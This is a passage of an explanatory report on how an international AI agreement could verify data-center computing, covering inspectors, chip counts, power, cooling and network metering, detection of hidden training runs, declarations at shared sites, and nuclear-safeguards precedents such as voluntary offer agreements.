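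In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors came from an institution in 47.4% of cases in treaties with more parties, compared with 4.9% in two-party treaties. Institutions also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states did.

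Andersson Sundén and colleagues also found that all ten clauses against interfering with states' own surveillance, such as satellite imagery, and all seven bans on concealment were in two-party treaties. They think an AI treaty with many parties should protect such surveillance too.

One proposal is for a new inspectorate that would rely mainly on continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Its inspectors would routinely visit the largest sites, and would visit any site when the data looked unusual or a state asked. Unusual data could also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without a state having to request one. States have often declined to request such inspections when the suspect had a powerful ally.

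The study came out of a two-day research event, and its data cover what states agreed to, not which inspections caught violations. It supports the claim that a large treaty would probably need an institution, but it provides little evidence about how well that institution would detect a hidden rack.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also see three limits to the comparison with arms control. One is that AI chips, unlike sarin, have civilian uses. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous. This affects rules about use more than design checks, because inspectors can check whether a rack is in its declared position without judging what its chips are used for.

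An inspectorate would also have difficulty matching industry pay. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate could partly avoid this problem by hiring electrical, network and building engineers for design checks. The OPCW has only about 100 inspectors, and the sampled count of the world's chips would occupy most of a staff that size for a full year.

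The last limit is that AI changes quickly, which can make design checks outdated. Chemical weapons inspectors still largely use procedures from 1997, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. A procedure for opening today's four-chip trays might not suit the next generation of racks.

### Has anyone tried it?

Nobody appears to have published an account of a trial inspection of a data center for an AI agreement. The search for one was limited and could have missed a small or confidential trial.

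The closest existing practice comes from US export controls. In June 2025, US agents and Singaporean officials checked Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, on site and interviewed one of its executives. The visit was part of an investigation into suspected chip diversion, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’ list in June 2025* reports that the US government called it an "end-use check". In such a check, inspectors determine whether exported goods are where they should be and serve the stated purpose, but they don't compare the building with a declared design.

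In November 2026, Megaspeed said it had cooperated with US inspections and had hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The inspections had evidently not settled the public questions about its chips. A census led by a firm Megaspeed pays may not settle them either, unless independent inspectors can check a sample.

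In another case, a serial number was enough to identify a rack's manufacturer without an inspection. In November 2026, Bloomberg found the serial number of a restricted Blackwell rack in loan documents for equipment at a Shanghai data center. A public warranty database identified the manufacturer as Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company. Gigabyte initially declined to name the buyer or the date of sale, but later said it had shipped the rack legally to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

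The serial number connected the manufacturer's records with the Shanghai documents, but it didn't show how the rack got from Malaysia to China. It also identified only the rack, so someone would have to open the trays to confirm that the original 72 chips were still inside.

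## What can meters at a data center's boundary show?

Between visits, inspectors would depend on instruments at the data center's boundary. A monitored gate can record the chips that enter and leave, much as a flow key measurement point (KMP) records nuclear material, and inspectors can later count the chips to check the record. Electricity meters, cooling sensors and network links give evidence of the chips' use, but nobody can measure that use again later.

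| Measurement point | What instruments record | What it indicates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and loading bays | Racks, trays and serial numbers | Number of chips inside | Chips that take another route |
| Electricity feeds | Power over time | How hard the equipment is working, sometimes the type of work | An unmetered cable or generator |
| Cooling loops | Coolant flow and temperature | Heat from the equipment | Changes that last only seconds |
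| Network links | Volume of data, or fingerprints of it | Contact with other sites, which jobs ran | An unmonitored link |

The examples below use the earlier site, which has 100 MW of IT power and 769 racks, each with 72 chips and a load of 130 kW. The site's chips, about 55,000 in total, are divided here among four equal halls.

### Watching the gates

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech way to track chips. Inspectors would count the chips in each data center and install security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. Inspectors could start immediately if states gave them access.

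In the arms-control precedent, American inspectors monitored trucks leaving the Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. An inspector at the exit can learn what a factory ships without studying how the factory works, so an AI company might accept similar monitoring at a data center's boundary.

Traffic through the gate would usually be light. If the operator sends 1% of the site's four-chip trays out for repair each month, about 138 trays leave and 138 replacements arrive, about five a day in each direction. A small team could check every serial number against the chip list. A refit would bring more traffic, but the operator would have to announce it under the notice rules suggested earlier.

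Chips are much easier to hide than missiles. A technician can carry a tray, or remove a single chip and put it in a bag, so inspectors would have to watch the staff doors and outgoing waste as well as the trucks. They would also need to check what comes in, because undeclared chips that enter and leave unseen cause no discrepancy in the chip account.

If a tray of declared chips passes the gate undetected, the next full count will be four chips short, so the gate and the count serve as checks on each other.

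### Three ways to account for chip-hours

Baker and colleagues describe three methods of "compute accounting", their term for comparing declared uses with the chips' total use. All three also require verifying the declared jobs, such as by rerunning parts of them.

| Method | Total use | Use that the declared jobs explain |
|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient software | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization) |
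| Estimate operations from power | Operations inferred from measurements | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated calculations |
| Match power patterns | Active chip-hours | Chip-hours with the pattern expected from a declared job |

The first method depends on utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose each chip can perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁹ per hour, and the operator declares a training run of 5.4 × 10²⁵ operations. At 50% utilization, the run needs 3 million chip-hours. If the meters indicate 3.2 million chip-hours, the operator has to explain the extra 200,000.

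But if the operator's engineers reach 60% utilization, the run takes only 2.5 million chip-hours and the operator can hide another 500,000. An honest operator that reaches only 40% needs 3.75 million and appears to be hiding 750,000. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming the highest utilization achievable in practice and helping honest operators reach it, perhaps with compensation.

The second method counts operations instead of hours. During training, software often repeats a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the stored result. The chips perform these repeated operations, but the declared total leaves them out, so an agreement would have to cap them. Banning them would simplify the accounting but make training considerably less efficient. The problem mostly disappears for inference, which means running a finished model, because inference normally doesn't repeat calculations.

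For the third method, inspectors need to know what power pattern each declared job should produce. They could calculate the pattern or measure it by running the job on similar hardware that they trust. A cheating operator might be able to run the job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its power pattern, and Baker and colleagues want researchers to test whether this is possible. The third method can also support the first, because an algorithm that raises utilization unexpectedly might change the power pattern.

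### Converting power into operations

To estimate operations from power, inspectors would multiply the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips get from each unit of energy, then add up the results:

N = ∫ P(t) × e(M(t)) dt

N is the number of operations over the period, P(t) is the power in watts, and e is the number of operations per joule. The value of e depends on M(t), a set of other measurements such as the chips' temperature.

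At a constant 100 MW, the example site uses 8.64 × 10¹² joules a day. That energy supports 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations at 2 trillion operations per joule, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ at 3 trillion. The difference is more than eight times the limit for a single training run in MIRI's draft treaty. A perfect electricity meter would not reduce this difference, because the uncertainty is in e, the number of operations per joule.

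One reason for this uncertainty is utilization, which Baker and colleagues say ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, hardware and software. Chips also use energy to move data and lose some through leakage, and a faster clock raises their power use by more than it raises their speed.

The format of the numbers matters even more. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy per operation on NVIDIA A100 chips, an older model. Switching from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers cut it by a factor of about 13.5. The values of the numbers changed it by a further factor of almost two, since multiplying zeros takes less energy. Across all the tests, the chips performed between 51 billion and 1.3 trillion operations per joule.

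An operator could exploit this range. Suppose it declares a job in a 16-bit format, and inspectors can confirm that the job ran in that format. An honest run could use anything from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The operator could run the job with as little energy as possible and put the energy it saves into hidden 8-bit work, which can take as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation, and the total would still look normal.

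Kimpson and colleagues calculate how much work could be hidden, as a multiple of what the chip could do in the same period at full speed in the declared format. In the worst case, the declared job uses 42% of that capacity. Energy and time then set the same limit:

- allowed by energy: 0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 = 1.16
- allowed by time: (1 − 0.42) × 2 = 1.16

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip draws when it isn't computing. The 2 comes from the A100 being twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers. The hidden work could therefore exceed the most the chip could have done in the declared format.

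This is an upper limit that no real job may reach, partly because the 8-bit operations that use the least energy multiply zeros, which computes nothing useful. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid 0.41 of the chip's capacity without using more energy than an honest run. The maximum for an A100 under these conditions lies between the two figures.

Inspectors could lower the limit to 0.34 by rerunning the declared job on similar hardware. If they could also assume that the hidden work resembled a real language model on a chip that was already warm, the limit would fall to 0.059. But the rerun helps only if inspectors know the clock speed of the operator's chips, which they can't yet measure reliably. If they don't know the clock speed, the limit stays at about 1.

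Kimpson and colleagues used the chip's own energy counter and have not extended the calculation to a whole facility. An external meter would also include cooling and power supply losses, which would make the estimate less certain. Estimating operations from power alone therefore looks like the weakest of the three accounting methods, at least against an operator who is trying to cheat.

### How many chips fit inside a metering error?

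Even a simple estimate of how many chips are running requires accurate meters. At the example site, a 1% metering error is 1 MW, enough to power nearly eight racks, or about 550 chips. Over 90 days, those chips could provide 1.2 million chip-hours.

A meter on the site's main supply also measures the power used for cooling and other overheads, which inspectors have to subtract. If their estimate of these overheads is off by 5% of a 100 MW computing load, the error is 5 MW, enough to power about 2,800 chips.

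Even the 1% error matters under a limit as strict as the one in MIRI's draft, because 550 Blackwell chips running at half their rated 4-bit speed would reach that limit in about four days.

Meters closer to the chips reduce the error in each reading:

| Position of meters | Number of meters | Computing load on each | 1% error on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 1 | 100 MW | About 550 chips |
| Hall | 4 | 25 MW | About 140 chips |
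| Rack | 769 | 130 kW | Less than one chip |

Rack meters also leave out the main cooling plant. If the meters' errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the error for the whole site falls to about 36 kW, the power draw of 20 chips. If the manufacturer calibrated every meter to read 1% low, the site total is 1 MW too low. Inspectors would therefore need to calibrate some of the meters themselves.

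Adding meters also means installing more equipment, and inspectors would have to protect every meter against tampering. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters may be enough for an entire data center, while precise measurements of individual chips could require changes to the servers. The operator would want to examine a sample of the meters to make sure they weren't collecting anything beyond the intended measurements, and inspectors could read the logs on site under the operator's supervision.

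It would help to meter the racks, the halls and the whole site. After allowing for other equipment and losses, the rack readings should add up to the hall reading, and the hall readings to the site reading. A mismatch could reveal an undeclared load, but a cable that bypassed every meter would not affect any of the sums. Inspectors would have to find such a cable by searching the building or checking how much heat the building gives off.

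The heat that water carries away equals its flow rate multiplied by its heat capacity and its rise in temperature. If the water warms by 10 °C, removing 100 MW takes about 2,400 kg of water per second. A secret 5 MW supply would leave the electricity readings at 100 MW but raise the heat to 105 MW, and the same flow of water would warm by 10.5 °C. The temperature sensors would have to be accurate, because an error of 0.1 °C in the measured rise would change the calculated heat by 1 MW.

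### Recognizing training from its power use

Recent experiments give more reason than Scher and Thiergart had in 2024 to think that a chip's power use can show what work it is doing, but most of these experiments measured single chips or used simulations.

The simplest source of data is the chip itself, which reports its power, temperature and activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected these readings from 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. Their detection software was 98.2% accurate on average across 20 types of disguise, but only 42.6% accurate against the hardest, according to Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. A greater weakness is that the operator's own software delivers the readings,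 so it could replace them with old or invented ones.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, at 10 million readings per second, while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws noticeably less power during the step in which it updates the model.

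They then made 680 recordings of training disguised as inference. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69%. After learning from other disguises, the software still caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four methods and 48 to 88% for the hardest one. An additional rule raised the latter to at least 98%. These results are strong but come from a single H200. An inspectorate would also need a secure probe on every chip it wanted to monitor.

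A meter for a whole facility would be more practical. About once a second, all the chips in a large training run compute and then exchange results, so their combined power rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Inference has no comparable rhythm because users' requests arrive at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) developed software to find the training rhythm and track it as it speeds up or slows down.

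The software detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1% of recordings without a large training run. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady, but only 23% when it varied as much as it might in a troubled run. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. An ordinary billing meter that records only total energy would not show the rhythm.

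A 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an innocent site, so inspectors would do better to judge a whole day's recordings together. When the software did this with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it caught at least 87% of runs that used the best of eight disguises. In small-scale training tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model.

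Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, so these figures depend on how realistic their simulation is. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can set off the alarm. An operator could also install enough batteries to smooth out the site's power draw completely, a case they did not simulate. The method is promising for identifying sites that need a closer look, but it can't show which model the operator trained.

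### Fingerprinting network traffic

The simplest network meter counts how much data crosses a link. The exchange of updates described earlier, for a model with 500 billion parameters, moves one terabyte. A site serving a million tokens (fragments of words) per second, at four bytes each, sends only about 14 gigabytes an hour. Inspectors might ask why a site that only serves text sends a terabyte every hour. The explanation could be innocent, such as a backup or a transfer of training data.

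No published experiment appears to have measured how reliably network traffic distinguishes training from other work. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, proposes a more ambitious use of network taps that would let inspectors check individual jobs later:

1. A tap copies the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside network. It turns each block of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the data.
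2. The tap sends the hashes to the inspectors. The operator recalculates them to make sure the tap sent nothing else, and keeps the original data or a way to reproduce it.
3. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random. The operator has to put the matching data into isolated computers inside the data center.
4. Computers trusted by each side check the data against the hashes, rerun the calculation and look for violations.
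5. If the computers agree, they release a minimal result, such as the hashes of any suspicious data.

If the operator can't produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different result or the computers' results differ, the two sides investigate, since the cause could be a technical fault.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable. If a fraction p of the operator's records is false and inspectors check n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 300 checks, inspectors have a 95% chance of catching an operator that falsifies 1% of its records. For the same chance of catching one that falsifies 0.1%, they need about 3,000 checks. A larger site doesn't need more checks, but 0.1% of its records represents more computing. At the example site, 0.1% is equivalent to about 55 chips running full-time.

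The inspectors and the operator would negotiate the size of the monitored group. For inference, Cankaya suggests groups of a few hundred chips, or about four racks. Training would need a group as large as the whole cluster, or taps on the much faster links between the chips. The data hall could still be the unit for counting chips, with the monitored group as the unit for checking jobs.

### What the tap design takes for granted

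Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, 55,000 of them would cost about $1.7 billion, so the system should cost less than $170 million, and ideally less than $17 million. The real cost could be higher than this target. The system should also work with existing chips, and inspectors should be able to install it within weeks or months.

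The design makes several assumptions:

- Inspectors can monitor who enters the data center, which devices they touch, the taps' cables and the outer perimeter.
- No other route, such as a hidden radio link, can carry much data past the taps.
- The operator records enough detail about its hardware and software for the computers to reproduce its calculations exactly.
- A state that cheats wants to avoid detection, so a good chance of catching it is a deterrent.

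*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that doesn't require either side to trust the other's chips. Both sides can inspect the simple optical parts that copy the data, and each side's processors check the other's results.

Companies already use ordinary network taps on a large scale. Deutsche Börse, for example, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange. But those taps don't have to produce reliable records in a building controlled by a government that wants to falsify them.

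Many parts of Cankaya's system are untested. Its cost depends on the traffic that enters and leaves an AI data center, and nobody has published a breakdown of that traffic. Engineers still have to show that they can reliably copy data from the fastest optical links under realistic conditions. The taps also need a filter that removes messages hidden in the format or timing of the data. Researchers have built one with a programmable switch, but Cankaya wants one with fixed circuits, which would be harder to tamper with. Security experts would then have to attack the complete system to see whether they could run an undeclared job and get the results out.

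Even a system that works well will sometimes produce a mismatch because of a software error or a random fault in a chip. A cheating state can blame its violations on faults if inspectors excuse every mismatch, but the agreement could soon collapse if they treat each one as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to measure how often false alarms occur and agree in advance on how to investigate them.

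## How can a data center with many customers and uses be declared?

A meter on a shared data hall records the power of every job inside, whoever the jobs belong to. To find out whose they are, inspectors depend on declarations. Who can make them depends on how the site is shared, and three kinds of sharing are easy to confuse:

- A colocation landlord leases space, power and cooling to tenants, who install their own machines.
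- A cloud provider owns machines and rents them to many customers.
- A single owner runs AI and other work, such as physics simulations, on the same chips.

| Case | Who knows the chip count | Who knows the use | Who could sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Each tenant, for its own chips | Each tenant, or the tenant's customers | Landlord for the building, tenants for chips and use |
| Cloud provider | The provider | Mainly the customers | Provider for chips and chip-hours, large customers for use |
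| One owner, mixed use | The owner | The owner | The owner |

The cases can also overlap. A cloud provider may lease a hall from a landlord and rent its machines to a company that resells the computing time.

### Who answers for what

A landlord knows how much power each tenant leases, and that power limits how many chips the tenant can run. With 5 MW, a tenant can run at most 21 Rubin racks at full power, or about 1,500 chips. But the landlord may never open the racks, so only the tenant can declare what they contain.

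European nuclear law divides this responsibility. The European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) runs its own safeguards alongside the IAEA's. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025), each nuclear site has a representative who collects the information for a general description of the site and submits it on time. The operators of the installations remain responsible for the description's correctness and completeness, except for buildings without nuclear material, for which the member state is responsible.

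At a data center, the landlord could act as the site representative, while each tenant would be responsible for its own chips. Someone would also have to be responsible for unleased rooms, since one could hold an undeclared cluster. On the European model, the state would be responsible for those rooms.

Some of a data center's tenants will be abroad, and others will have left. Under the Euratom regulation, if someone outside the community controls an installation, its local management has to meet the obligations. *Scope and conduct of complementary access*, a US federal regulation on IAEA visits (eCFR), requires a previous owner to provide records that the current one doesn't have. A data center would need a similar rule for tenants, who could otherwise take their logs when they leave.

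A cloud provider can declare more than a landlord can, because it owns the chips and, as Baker and colleagues point out, the industry normally bills by the chip-hour. The provider's invoices should therefore show how much computing each customer used, but not what it was used for. The customer's own records give inspectors a second figure to compare with the invoices, much as they can compare the weights that a shipper and a receiver record for the same uranium.

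The owner of a mixed-use site knows which chips are there and how they are used, so only the owner needs to sign the declaration. That also makes the declaration the hardest to check, because no customer has records that could contradict it.

### A hall that changes between Monday and Friday

Suppose a 25 MW hall runs 7,200 Rubin chips around the clock, or 172,800 chip-hours a day. AI uses 60% of those chip-hours on Monday and 90% on Friday, and physics simulations use the rest. If both kinds of work draw the same power per chip, AI accounts for 15 MW on Monday and 22.5 MW on Friday.

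The operator could move AI into a separate hall, declare the whole hall as AI, or declare a share that changes from day to day:

| Remedy | Monday's record | Friday's record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI hall with 6,480 chips | 103,680 AI chip-hours; 2,160 chips idle | 155,520 AI chip-hours; no chips idle | What the chips in the other hall do |
| Whole hall | 172,800 chip-hours, all counted as AI | The same | How much of the work was AI |
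| Changing share | 103,680 AI chip-hours, 69,120 other | 155,520 AI chip-hours, 17,280 other | Whether the split is true |

Separate halls are easy to inspect but expensive. The AI hall needs 6,480 chips for Friday's work and the other hall needs 2,880 for Monday's simulations, for a total of 9,360, 30% more than before. The operator could reduce that number somewhat by spreading the work more evenly over the week. A bigger weakness is that the chips in the simulation hall could also run AI, so inspectors can't ignore that hall.

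If the operator declares the whole hall as AI, there is no split between AI and other work to misreport. This suits a rule that caps AI chip-hours, although Monday's simulations would count as 69,120 chip-hours against the operator's cap. It works less well for a rule about what AI models can do, because a simulation produces no model to test.

The changing share is the most accurate record if the operator is honest. But if AI took up 70% of the hall on Monday and the operator declared 60%, the operator would be hiding 17,280 chip-hours. At half the chips' rated 4-bit speed, that is just enough for 10²⁴ operations, the limit on a training run in MIRI's draft treaty. A declared percentage is therefore of little use without a log of the jobs behind it.

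Nuclear accounting also deals with changing shares. Some uranium in Europe is subject to extra obligations under agreements with other countries. Operators may mix it with other uranium unless an agreement forbids this. If 60 kg of this uranium goes into a 100 kg mixture, 60% of the product, waste and losses carries the obligation. With the Commission's authorization, an operator can also report a pool of mixed material under a single code. The operator must then know the total for each obligation at all times and report the totals every month.

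This arrangement is safer than a changing AI share, because the other 40 kg also stays under safeguards. If the operator of the hall could declare 60% as AI and keep the rest out of the account, inspectors would be unable to track 69,120 chip-hours on Monday. It would be better to declare all 7,200 chips and all their chip-hours, and to count each hour as AI unless the operator can show it went to something else.

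### How can an operator show that a job isn't AI?

In a short appendix, Baker and colleagues list options for non-AI work on AI chips. The operator could choose either of these on its own:

- Run the job on chips that aren't specialized for AI, such as general-purpose processors.
- Use a neural network for the task, so that inspectors can check the job as AI.

The operator and the inspectors could also work together in one of these ways:

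- Use a verification method designed for that kind of job, perhaps one similar to the methods for checking AI training.
- Classify the job as non-AI from its code, the way it moves data or the design of the cluster.
- Examine the job openly if it isn't sensitive.

The appendix gives no test results for any of them. Moving simulations to general-purpose processors would solve the problem with separate halls, since the second hall would no longer need AI chips. But it would slow down jobs that the operator put on AI chips for speed. A neural network might replace a weather simulation, but not a calculation that needs an exact answer.

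For the jobs that stay on AI chips, inspectors could rerun parts of a simulation and compare the results, but they would need a suitable method for each kind of work. Classification is quicker but easier to fool, because an operator could show inspectors the code for a simulation and then run something else. Power signatures could help reveal the switch. Open examination is the simplest choice for a university's climate simulation, but it doesn't work for simulations that must stay secret.

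A mix of jobs also lets the operator hide computing by misreporting which machine did what. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server can do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, while another can do 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims that the first server did A and the second did B, which accounts for 100 operations of each. If the first server actually did B and the second did A, the operator got 200 of each and hid half of the work. Baker and colleagues would counter this by requiring the operator to assign jobs efficiently, which an honest operator would want to do anyway.

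### Should cloud providers have to know their customers?

Banks have to check who their customers are and who ultimately owns or controls them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that companies renting out large amounts of AI computing make similar checks. Above a threshold based on the type and number of chips, the provider would verify the identity of each customer and its beneficial owners. The government could also define high-risk profiles, and the provider would have to report customers who fit them.

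The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that US cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. The proposal drew part of its authority from Executive Order 14110, which is now defunct. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. Even under such a rule, a verified identity would not show whether the customer was training a model or simulating an aircraft wing.

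Two US export rules from 2026 require more, but only for certain chips and customers. The January rule on exports to China and Macau covers recipients that rent out the chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the applicant must verify that nobody will transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the license, or without BIS authorization.

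The November rule also applies if a data center's customer trains or provides models for a company from a restricted country, according to Katten. Suppliers and data centers may therefore have to find out who their customers' customers are, who owns them and how they use the computing power. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not provide this information. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 18 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

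These rules come close to classifying workloads, but they mainly cover who the work is for. An AI agreement would also need to require large customers to declare whether their jobs were training, inference or non-AI work.

A threshold would keep the number of declarations manageable. Suppose two customers each rent 3,000 of the hall's 7,200 chips, and another 120 customers rent ten each. If only customers with at least 1,000 chips have to declare their use, two declarations cover 83% of the chips. The provider would report the remaining 1,200 chips as a single total.

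But the 120 small customers could all belong to one company. Running at half their rated speed, their chips could together reach MIRI's limit in about 13 hours. Checking beneficial owners would help the provider notice the connection. If the company spread its rentals over several providers, each would see only a small customer, and an inspectorate would have to compare the providers' customer lists.

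### Nuclear plants with a military side

France is the EU's only state with nuclear weapons, and some French plants may handle both civil and defence material. The Euratom regulation distinguishes these situations:

| Use of the plant | Design declaration | Accounting rules |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned to defence | Not required | Do not apply |
| Civil at some times, defence at others | Required | Cover all civil material |
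| Civil and defence at the same time | Required, with exceptions for national security | Cover all civil material |

The same rules can apply to part of a plant. The Commission and France agree on the detailed procedures, and in some cases inspectors may see specially agreed records instead of the usual shipping documents.

This arrangement protects information about the defence material and about restricted parts of the plant. The civil material stays in the accounts even when it is in the same building as defence material. The Commission doesn't check what the plant does with the defence material, so it can't draw up a balance for the whole plant.

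A data hall could alternate in the same way, running military jobs from Monday to Wednesday and civilian jobs the rest of the week. The operator would declare the hall's chips, power and cables but keep the military jobs secret, so inspectors could never recount the chip-hours those jobs used.

Even a small exemption can therefore allow a large amount of computing. If the government reserved 10% of the hall, or 720 chips, for 90 days, it would have 1.56 million chip-hours. At half their rated speed, the chips would perform about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times MIRI's limit. An agreement that exempts military work would have to limit the chip-hours as well as the number of chips.

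### Letting inspectors in under restrictions

Managed access lets inspectors enter a sensitive place while the host hides what they don't need to see. Under Article 7 of the IAEA's model additional protocol, a state can request managed access to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The restrictions must not stop the IAEA from doing the work needed to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

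The United States also uses managed access where civil and national-security work share a site, a right that states without nuclear weapons don't have. The State Department's *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002) lists measures that hosts can take:

- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment;
- log off computers and turn off devices that show data;
- limit instruments and samples to the purpose of the visit;
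- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

Under current US rules, inspectors also normally cannot see financial, pricing, personnel, patent and most sales and research records. The leader of the US team that accompanies them can release these records if appropriate and necessary. If the restrictions prevent inspectors from achieving their aims, the team must make "every reasonable effort" to offer another way to achieve them, but it is not required to succeed. The United States can also refuse access altogether on national-security grounds.

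These measures would work well for a chip count but badly for an account of use, because the evidence of use is on the computers that staff have just logged off. Inspectors would also need most of the sales records that US rules withhold, since a cloud provider's invoices show who used the chip-hours. A data-center version could let inspectors see the hours on each invoice but hide the price.

### Privacy, trade secrets and government work

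A small company that rents ten chips for a week can reasonably object to foreign inspectors learning what it does. Baker and colleagues leave such small uses out of their proposals, partly to avoid intruding on small users. Providers could also replace small customers' names with codes and reveal only a sample of the names. But if each provider used its own codes, inspectors couldn't tell when one company had rented from several providers. Shared codes would fix this, but someone would have to hold the list matching them to names.

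Disclosure puts large customers at greater risk. If an AI company is the hall's main customer, a competitor who sees a rise from 60% to 90% within a week could infer that a new training run has begun. The most accurate remedy therefore also reveals the most, while a whole-hall declaration would show the same 7,200 chips before and after the rise.

The usual safeguard is to require inspectors to keep what they learn confidential. The model additional protocol, for example, requires the IAEA to have rules on handling secrets, confidentiality conditions for its staff and procedures for breaches. Such rules reduce the risk of a leak but can't undo one. It would be safer to keep the daily job log on site, as with the chip lists, and send the inspectorate only quarterly totals, though a false entry could then go unnoticed until the next visit.

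Government work varies in how much protection it needs. A tax office's jobs contain private data, but an inspector can count the chips that run them without seeing anyone's tax return. Military jobs are harder to declare, because even the amount of computing they use may be secret.

For military work, a separate hall is the best of the three remedies. If the hall had its own power feed and no data cables to the civilian halls, inspectors could meter the feed and count chips as they passed through the door, without going inside. This would tell them the hall's size without revealing what it was used for. A government that refused to reveal even the size would have to leave the building out of the declaration.

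## What does declaring only some facilities achieve?

A government that left its military data centers out of a declaration would be following a nuclear precedent. The non-proliferation treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) and does not require them to accept safeguards, but all five have signed a voluntary offer agreement (VOA). The IAEA explains that under a VOA, the state offers a list of eligible facilities and the agency may select some for safeguards.

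### Why the weapon states made offers

During the treaty negotiations of the 1960s, industrial countries without nuclear weapons feared that safeguards would hurt their nuclear companies. German and Japanese plants would have to admit inspectors and risk exposing trade secrets, while their American and British competitors would not. In December 1967, the United States and the United Kingdom offered to accept safeguards on their civil plants. West Germany and Japan publicly stressed the importance of these offers, which helped persuade industrial countries to accept the treaty.

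The US agreement aims to show other states that they "would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage", according to the preamble in the text published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). *Voluntary Offer Agreement*, from the British regulator ONR, gives the same reason for such offers in general.

The Soviet Union described its offer as an act of good will, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 21 February 1985* (1985). It also wanted to help the agency develop its methods. China had not yet joined the treaty when it signed its agreement. The IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988* (1989), the text of that agreement, refers instead to promoting peaceful nuclear energy.

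Most of the offers took years to become agreements. The US agreement entered into force on 9 December 1980, thirteen years after the offer, according to a US defence agency's overview, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. China announced its offer in 1985, and its agreement took effect in 1989. The Soviet Union moved faster. Its agreement took effect in June 1985, and inspectors had already visited Soviet facilities when China announced its offer that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*.

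### Five agreements and eleven facilities

Adams (2017), in *Comparison of the Obligations Contained in Voluntary Offer Safeguards Agreements*, notes that few people understand how the five states' obligations differ. The main difference is what the state has to offer:

| State | First agreement in force | What the state offers | Facilities under safeguards in 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980 | All facilities without direct national-security significance | One store |
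| United Kingdom | 1978 | All facilities, or parts of them, with exclusions only for national security | One enrichment plant, two stores |
| France | 1981 | Facilities on a list that France provides | One fuel fabrication plant, one reprocessing plant, one enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1985 | Peaceful facilities that the state designates | One store |
| China | 1989 | Civil facilities that the state designates | One power reactor, one research reactor, one enrichment plant |

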